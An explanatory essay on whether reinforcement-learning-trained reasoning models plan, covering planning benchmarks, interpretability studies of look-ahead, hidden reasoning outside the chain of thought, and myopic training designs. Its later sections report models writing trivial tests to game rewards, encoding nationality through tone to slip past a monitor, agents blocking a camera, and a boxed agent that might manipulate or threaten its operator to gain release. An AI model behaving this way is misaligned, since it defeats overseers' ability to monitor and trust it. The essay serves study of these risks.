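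If most of the gain comes from longer chains, much of the work happens while the model is answering. That favours claim 1 if the model uses the extra text to compare approaches, not just to calculate more carefully. It also leaves more room for the self-direction in claim 3, because the model has to choose how to use a long chain.

The small-model experiments barely test this effect. In Karan and Du's tests, the Qwen model's average response on MATH500 grew only from 600 to 671 tokens after RLVR, so very little of its 29-point gain came from length. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, had up to 256,000 tokens for each olympiad problem. A study of short answers can show that RLVR mostly sharpens them without showing what it does to a chain of thought hundreds of times longer.

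The amount of training also differs. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 attempts, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero in January 2025. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Many of the small-model results also come from Qwen2.5 models, which respond unusually well to reinforcement learning, as the comparison with Llama showed.

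*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that large recent base models can solve difficult problems without examples, though only in a small share of attempts. Sharpening needs these occasional successes to work on, so the explanation could still hold at larger scales.

But for long solutions, the distinction between sharpening and new ability starts to break down, because small gains at each step multiply, as in the ten-step proof discussed earlier. In a 200-step proof, raising the chance of a correct choice at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about one in 1.4 billion to about one in eight. This is pure sharpening, since every correct choice was already the base model's most likely one. Yet no practical number of samples from the base model would have produced the proof.

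## How reasoning models do on planning puzzles with known solutions

A model's planning is easier to measure on puzzles than in a long proof, because a program can check every step of a puzzle answer and often calculate the shortest possible plan. Researchers can also enlarge or disguise a puzzle to see where a model starts to fail.

### A three-block problem

In classical planning, a state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. A problem consists of a starting state, the possible actions and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a planner is a program that finds one.

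In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a hand moves one block at a time. Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, nothing is on A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | C is on the table, the hand is empty |
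| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Put B on C | The hand holds B, nothing is on C | B is on C, the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Put A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | A is on B, the hand is empty |

The solver has to consider what each move will allow later, because working on one half of the goal at a time fails here. If it puts A on B first, A has to come off again before B can move. If it puts B straight onto C, it buries A under both.

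Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in about 59 million, so planners need a way to guide their search. One old method estimates the remaining distance as if actions never undid anything. In the example, getting A onto B would then take three actions and getting B onto C would take two, which add up to an estimate of 5, while the true minimum is 6. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that ranking problems by this estimate closely matches ranking them by the length of their shortest plans, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three kinds of puzzle.

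### PlanBench and the renaming test

Researchers at Arizona State University developed the benchmark PlanBench in 2022. Its main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems, which involve three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported that the best earlier language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of these problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the first public version of o1, solved 97.8%.

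The researchers also gave the models the same problems with the names of the actions and facts replaced, so that nothing in the text mentioned blocks or stacking. Every earlier model solved less than 5% of these. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the renamed problems, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings.

Renaming is a good test because it changes nothing that a planner uses. The preconditions and effects stay the same, so every plan for the original problem still works once translated into the new names. But a model that mostly recalls Blocksworld solutions from its training text loses the words that cue that recall.

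Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, on the same 40 problems, replacing the names in stages. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. Since the problems were otherwise identical, replacing the names caused the drop.

Meaningless names are harder for both people and models to keep track of, so a drop in score when they are used does not prove that the model had recalled its earlier answers. A high score does not rule out recall either, because a model may recognise a familiar puzzle from its rules alone.

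Reasoning models handle renamed puzzles much better than models without reasoning training, but they write much more text to solve them. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, fell from 92% to 18% on one renamed version of Blocksworld. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on both versions. It typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed problem, far more than for an ordinary one, and it would not need the extra text if it simply remembered the answer.

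The first reasoning models still had weaknesses. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed 20 to 40 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds each. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the same group improved o1's results by pairing it with a program that checked its plans.

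### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on Blocksworld and three other puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
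- **Checker Jumping:** swap two groups of checkers along a line with one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

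Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, the 64,000 tokens available are enough for 12 disks, which need about 41,000, but not for 13, which need about 82,000. But the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, even though 8 disks need only about 2,600 tokens.

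In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early. Stopping early does not explain the errors, because with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at about 8 disks. The objection about length therefore holds only for the largest puzzles, and Apple removed those with more than 12 disks from its revised paper.

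Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) raise a better objection in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, which is that a model is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer puzzle. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 5 disks in 73% of attempts but 8 disks in only 8%. Shojaee and colleagues answered that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its sampling, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Their stronger evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If its error rate were constant, it would make its first mistake at about the same move in both puzzles.

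Accumulated errors therefore explain part of the collapse, and these are errors in carrying out a plan. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule that determines every move, so it tests planning poorly. The models did no better when given the algorithm, which also suggests that they had trouble with execution, since they probably knew the algorithm already. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the 20-disk puzzle into small steps for language models and completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

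The objection about River Crossing is right. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. They then dropped those puzzles and noted that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. With a boat for four, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which takes about 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the same steps repeat. With the smaller boat, few sequences are legal and no such pattern works. For this model, a puzzle's difficulty depended much more on how few ways there were to solve it than on how many moves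 it took.

The last objection is that Apple did not let the models write programs. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all their answers were correct, though he ran few trials. This shows that the models can produce the correct method, but the program is famous and they could have reproduced it from their training data.

Khan and colleagues found that without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved the small ones by writing a program that searched through the possible states. For a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, its first method failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another, which worked. In this run, the model predicted a plan's result and used that prediction to choose a different plan, as claim 1, about search, describes. But this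 is only one example, and the methods were already known.

### Frontier models against classical planners

By 2026 the best reasoning models could match classical planners on much larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The tasks included Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, delivery networks, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The classical planners used for comparison were LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, the winner of one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

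| Solver | Solved out of 360, original names | Solved out of 360, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core, and the models used vastly more computing power, so the comparison does not measure efficiency. Stronger models have come out since and may solve the tasks these models failed.

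Recognising the puzzles does not explain the results with random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought often identified four of the domains from their rules alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never identified the other four. With random names, it lost 7 of its 104 solved tasks in the domains it recognised and 7 of 141 in the others. If it had relied on remembering the domains, it should have lost many more in the second group.

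The models can therefore write long, valid plans in a formal world whose vocabulary they have never seen. But the prompt gives every relevant fact, actions always work, and the model writes its whole plan before anyone carries it out. It never has to notice that something unexpected has happened and find another way to reach its goal, so the scores give no evidence on claim 5, about persistent pursuit.

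### Recipes and search

A model can also produce a valid plan without searching. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld puzzles by taking every tower apart and building the goal from scratch. This method always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives. It takes fewer than four actions per block, so a puzzle with 477 blocks needs fewer than 1,908 actions. Finding the shortest plan is the difficult problem.

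Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores also vary by domain in a way that suggests it follows recipes. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts in a repetitive pattern, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, where one careless push can trap a box permanently, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

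A Google DeepMind team looked at whether the plans were as short as possible. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro many towers of blocks and asked it to collect certain target blocks into a new tower. In their main tests, each original tower held at most one target, and the length of the shortest plan was

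C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(T − 1)

Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, T is the number of targets, and the sum is over all targets. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does adding a target to the new tower. In one problem, the two targets had seven and three blocks on top of them, so the shortest plan took 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, while the classical planners failed at about 25. But the planners had only 60 seconds, and they were searching for plans that a short formula and a simple procedure can supply. The model's successful attempts used about 47 thinking tokens per step of the shortest plan, regardless of problem size. One would expect this constant rate from a model following a procedure, whereas a search through alternative plans would usually need more tokens per step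 as the alternatives multiplied.

Gemini also solved many of these problems when the researchers rewrote them as abstract graphs, with operations for detaching and attaching nodes, although it began to fail at smaller problem sizes than in the original version. It may have worked out the procedure from the new rules, or recognised the problems as Blocksworld.

Bohnet and colleagues then put two targets in each tower, so that clearing and stacking them one by one no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have followed a familiar procedure without comparing enough alternatives to find a shorter plan.

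## What studies of model internals show about looking ahead

Gemini's Blocksworld plans looked like the work of a fixed procedure, but written plans are indirect evidence of how a model produced them. Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Activations are the most direct place to apply the structural test for planning, because that test concerns how a system works inside.

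### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a chess network represents a later move, they record its activations in thousands of positions, along with the moves that followed, and train the probe to predict one from the other. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score

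w_k · h

where h is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose, because a powerful one might work out the move by itself.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although producing the sequence takes no planning.

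An intervention changes a network's activations while it is running. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the output shifts towards that of the second run, the network was using whatever those activations contained. Researchers can also set activations to zero or add a chosen vector to them. Only interventions can show that a network uses a representation of the future to choose its next step.

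### A chess network's next move but one

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on a Leela network with 109 million parameters, playing without a tree search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, which makes sense only because Black has to take it with a pawn and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

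A probe of the trained network predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the higher accuracy depended at least partly on what the network had learned.

The researchers made a small change to each puzzle position that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the changed square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take the probability from 50% to about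 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes between squares. Setting only the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This is good evidence that Leela sometimes chooses a move because of what it makes possible two moves later. However, the puzzles favour look-ahead, and the experiments followed only the best line of play, so they don't show that Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several lines, although how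 far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in the choice of move.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Leela may have learned to plan by copying a planner, since it was trained on the results of an earlier program's tree searches. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no planner to copy. It learned Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner and no separate model of what its moves would do. The puzzles had four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid.

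The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes covered the rest of the puzzle, so the network looked much further ahead than Leela did in the work of Jenner and colleagues.

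The arrows also changed while the network was computing. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one example, the network first represented a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. Making the player stand still for five steps gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and its internal plans became better predictions of what it later did.

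Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels to test their interventions. In one set, the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes. In the other, a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

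| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Player, random vectors | Box takes long route | Box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network was therefore using these representations to act. The evidence that it compares alternatives is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples in which one route replaces another, but it fits the other results. During training, extra thinking time began to help the network solve more puzzles only once its internal plans were well formed.

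This answers one doubt about reasoning models, whether reinforcement learning can produce planning without a built-in planner. But the network's design suited the task, because its activations formed a grid that matched the board and it ran three rounds of computation before every move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

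### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poetry gives researchers a specific future word to look for inside a language model. In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a couplet. Given a first line about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, meaning patterns of activation that stand for those words, were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

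When the researchers suppressed the feature for the planned word and activated another, the model changed both the line's ending and the words leading up to it. The same change at other points in the text had no effect. The model was therefore looking one line ahead and fitting the line to its ending. More than one candidate could be active at the line break, but that falls well short of comparing the lines each would lead to.

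Hanna and Ameisen defined planning by these two effects. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but this would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" for any capital.

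Their simplest test for backward planning used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing features of this kind made "an" less likely. This effect was much smaller when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so most of it went through those other features and wasn't a direct boost to "an" from the two words often occurring together.

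This kind of planning extends only about two words ahead. In couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a suitable rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found that they seldom planned far ahead. A model can rhyme without planning far ahead by writing most of the line, then referring back to the word it has to rhyme with and picking one that fits.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the same thing in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines ended with the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line to choose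 the rhyme, even though the same information was available at the break.

Anyone using only probes would have concluded that all three models plan. Size does not explain the difference, because the Llama model was more than twice as large as Gemma. Even Gemma's result is weaker than Haiku's, because the intervention showed that Gemma used a stored rhyme sound, not that it had chosen a particular word.

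### How much happens outside the chain of thought

None of the rhyme experiments required a chain of thought, so they provide little evidence about how a reasoning model uses a long one. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probes models' activations for signs of upcoming reasoning and concludes that models are unlikely to have worked out all of it before they start writing. This makes it less likely that a chain of thought merely reports a finished solution. But the rhyme results show that probes can't establish what a model does with the information they find.

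There is also a structural reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A 60-layer model can carry out at most 60 layers' worth of steps in sequence before it has to write something, and it can continue a longer sequence only by reading its own tokens back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on overseeing models through their written reasoning, states, "Long serial chains of cognition must pass through the chain of thought." But a model can do a lot of computation in 60 layers. Leela has only 15, and the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found took place within a single pass through them.

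The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent frontier models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning than earlier ones could. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in the institute's tests to solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, with no written working. The best model tested before it could solve problems that would take them about 6 minutes. By comparison, contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

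Much of this ability seems to come from pretraining. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models reason better without writing when their base models predict text better. The usual measure of prediction is log-perplexity,

−(1/n) Σ log p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of a text with n tokens. Lower is better. The researchers found that some changes to the network's design also help. Reinforcement learning had a different effect, which was that it can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two abilities, prediction and unwritten reasoning, improve together.

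If this is right, unwritten reasoning may soon grow faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined log-perplexities OpenAI published for 13 of its models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

Changes in design could weaken the argument about layers too. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token, so four passes through 60 layers would allow up to 240 sequential steps. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra works this way. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats this as rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. Like a looped model, the Sokoban network repeated its computation before acting, and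 it made better plans when it had more rounds.

Written reasoning is therefore harder to interpret as evidence of search, because it may partly describe work the model has already done. One commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its 2025 research, compared Claude's planning of rhymes to a case in which it settled on the number a calculation should reach and then wrote steps that led to it. In that case, the model planned the text of an argument rather than a way of finding the answer.

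Readers can also miss planning that a model doesn't write down. Claude Opus 5 might reject several approaches to an olympiad problem internally and write out only one. When a model solves a problem without any written working, the work happened inside the network, but the model could have compared approaches or recognized a familiar trick. AISI's figures measure how hard the problems were, so they can't be used to tell which of these happened.

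### Whether a network manages its own search

Claim 3, about managed search, requires the solver to direct its own effort as well as look ahead. The Sokoban network comes closest, because it extended several routes at once and dropped some that wouldn't work. Leela seems to consider several lines of play, but nobody has shown that it shifts effort from one to another. In the language models, the interventions revealed a target a few words or at most one line ahead, and the models mostly kept it.

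The best evidence for managed search comes from a small network trained on one puzzle, and even there people set the number of rounds per move. The interventions on the network also changed the plan itself. Bush and colleagues put "never" on the short route and pointed the network towards the long one, rather than making the short route look less promising and leaving the network to find another.

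The internal evidence is even thinner for reasoning models, because Arghal and colleagues' experiments on GPT-OSS-20B left it unclear how the model used its map of the grid. To test claim 3 directly, researchers would have to find where a reasoning model represents how well its current approach is going. They could then lower that estimate partway through a proof that was going well and see whether the model abandons the approach.

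## Whether training one problem at a time keeps the optimisation bounded

Even if a reasoning model plans while it works on a problem, it might not plan beyond that problem. RLVR scores each attempt separately, so software that acquired more computers, as in Bostrom's example, would get no reward for doing so in training unless the computers helped it pass the current check. This is probably the best reason to think that RLVR avoids what the critics feared. The strength of this reason depends on what an update can favour and on whether the trained model keeps to the same limits.

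### What one update can favour

For N problems, the training objective given earlier is an average of separate terms:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i E[ r(o_i, a_i) ], with o_i drawn from π_θ(· | q_i)

Each term contains one problem, one attempt at it and the reward for that attempt. To raise J, the algorithm moves the model's parameters roughly in the direction

Σ_i A_i · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(o_i,t | q_i, o_i,<t)

Here o_i,t is token t of attempt i, and o_i,<t is everything the model wrote before it in that attempt. The ∇ term is the change in parameters that makes the token more probable, and A_i is the attempt's advantage.

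An attempt's advantage scales the training updates for only that attempt's own tokens. Suppose a model could leave a note during one attempt that helps with the next problem. Writing the note lowers its chance of solving the current problem from 50% to 45% and raises its chance of solving the next from 50% to 90%, so the expected number solved rises from 1.0 to 1.35. But the gain of 0.4 is credited to the second attempt's tokens, while the note's tokens get only the loss of 0.05, so training makes such notes rarer.

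Attempts at the same problem affect one another's advantages through the group average, but this discourages cooperation between them. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeeded, if a successful attempt somehow helped a third attempt succeed, its own advantage would fall from +1.73 to +1.29.

Inside an attempt, the same formula has the opposite effect, because all the tokens share one advantage. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average push on a step s is roughly

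P(pass | s) − P(pass)

Suppose a model starts half its attempts by trying small cases and half by doing algebra, and passes 60% of the time with the first opening and 20% with the second. It passes 40% overall, so the push is +0.2 for small cases and −0.2 for algebra. Training favours small cases only because starting with them makes the model more likely to pass a check that may come 50,000 tokens later.

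RLVR therefore directly favours whatever helps the model pass the current attempt, including early steps that help only later in it, as the critics would expect, but not actions whose benefits come in later attempts.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Before RLVR, researchers had designed systems in which separate episodes were the main safety measure. As a worst case, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an oracle that only maximises reward, has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it, and would receive the highest possible reward if released. Such an oracle would give an answer that leads to its release.

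Their counterfactual oracle avoids this by means of a rare random event E, called an erasure. When an erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores it. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, F is the quantity in question, and o is the answer. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Whenever an answer could influence a reader, the first factor is zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing anyone.

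This matters when a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, but investors and customers react to a published forecast of x, changing the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x. A published forecast of 6 then leads to a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, the profit if no forecast is published. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way on 26 fictional companies, its error on the unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained too low because it was predicting profits without the effect of publication.

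The design restricts what people can ask. If someone wants to know whether a medical treatment will work, the operators must run a real trial of it after an erasure, or the oracle has no incentive to answer well. They must also never put an erased question to a second oracle, since the first could then take the second's influence into account. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model.

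RLVR resembles this design because, during training, a program scores the answers and people read few of them, so a training run is like a long series of erasures. In mathematics, F is also fixed, because the model's answer can't change which answer is correct. A developer would lose this protection by training a model on the accuracy of forecasts it had already published, even with one forecast per episode.

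### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let a person read the agent's answers but prevent that person from acting on them in the outside world until the episode is over. Their agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

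The agent chooses actions to maximise its total reward in the current episode. It might be able to persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then it would already have all the reward it was aiming for. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an agent that knew how to take over the world would gain nothing by doing so.

But the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it might learn this slightly wrong. It could come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and that the operator might be tricked into starting an outside process that changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this belief.

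Cohen and colleagues deal with the problem through the agent's prior beliefs. Each candidate model of the world gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events during an episode. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more memory cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. They assume that an accurate model uses more memory if it makes this episode's reward depend on what the agent causes outside. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually stops planning with such models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that the agent comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

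The formal result shows only that the agent is eventually safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, gives only informal reasons to think the agent would be safe before that point. Nobody can build the agent, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

Its weakest point is the operator. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are right, and it could threaten the operator. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would have little force, because the agent can reach the outside world only through the operator, who could choose not to act there. RLVR does better on this point when the judge is a proof checker, which the model can't persuade or threaten.

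### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

Both of these designs allow the system to plan freely within an episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit even that. At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r_t + E[ r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + … + r_T ]

where T is the last step of the episode. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the expected future rewards with a judgement:

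r_t + approval_t

The overseer approves an action according to how useful they estimate it will be later, without seeing how it turns out. A model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, the Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passes them. The model earned reward in the first step for writing valid and correct tests, and in the second mainly for passing them. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA used the same rewards but gave the first step no credit for success in the second. Models trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did much better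 on hidden tests. Ten runs of each method gave the same pattern.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that level. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it because the model learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones, then to decide by the tone. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing.

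The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The deciding factor was whether the summary got credit for the later decision.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the span directly, in a simple grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score with a second box. Agents that looked only one step ahead and were given good approval ratings pushed in one box as intended, while agents with a long enough span blocked the camera.

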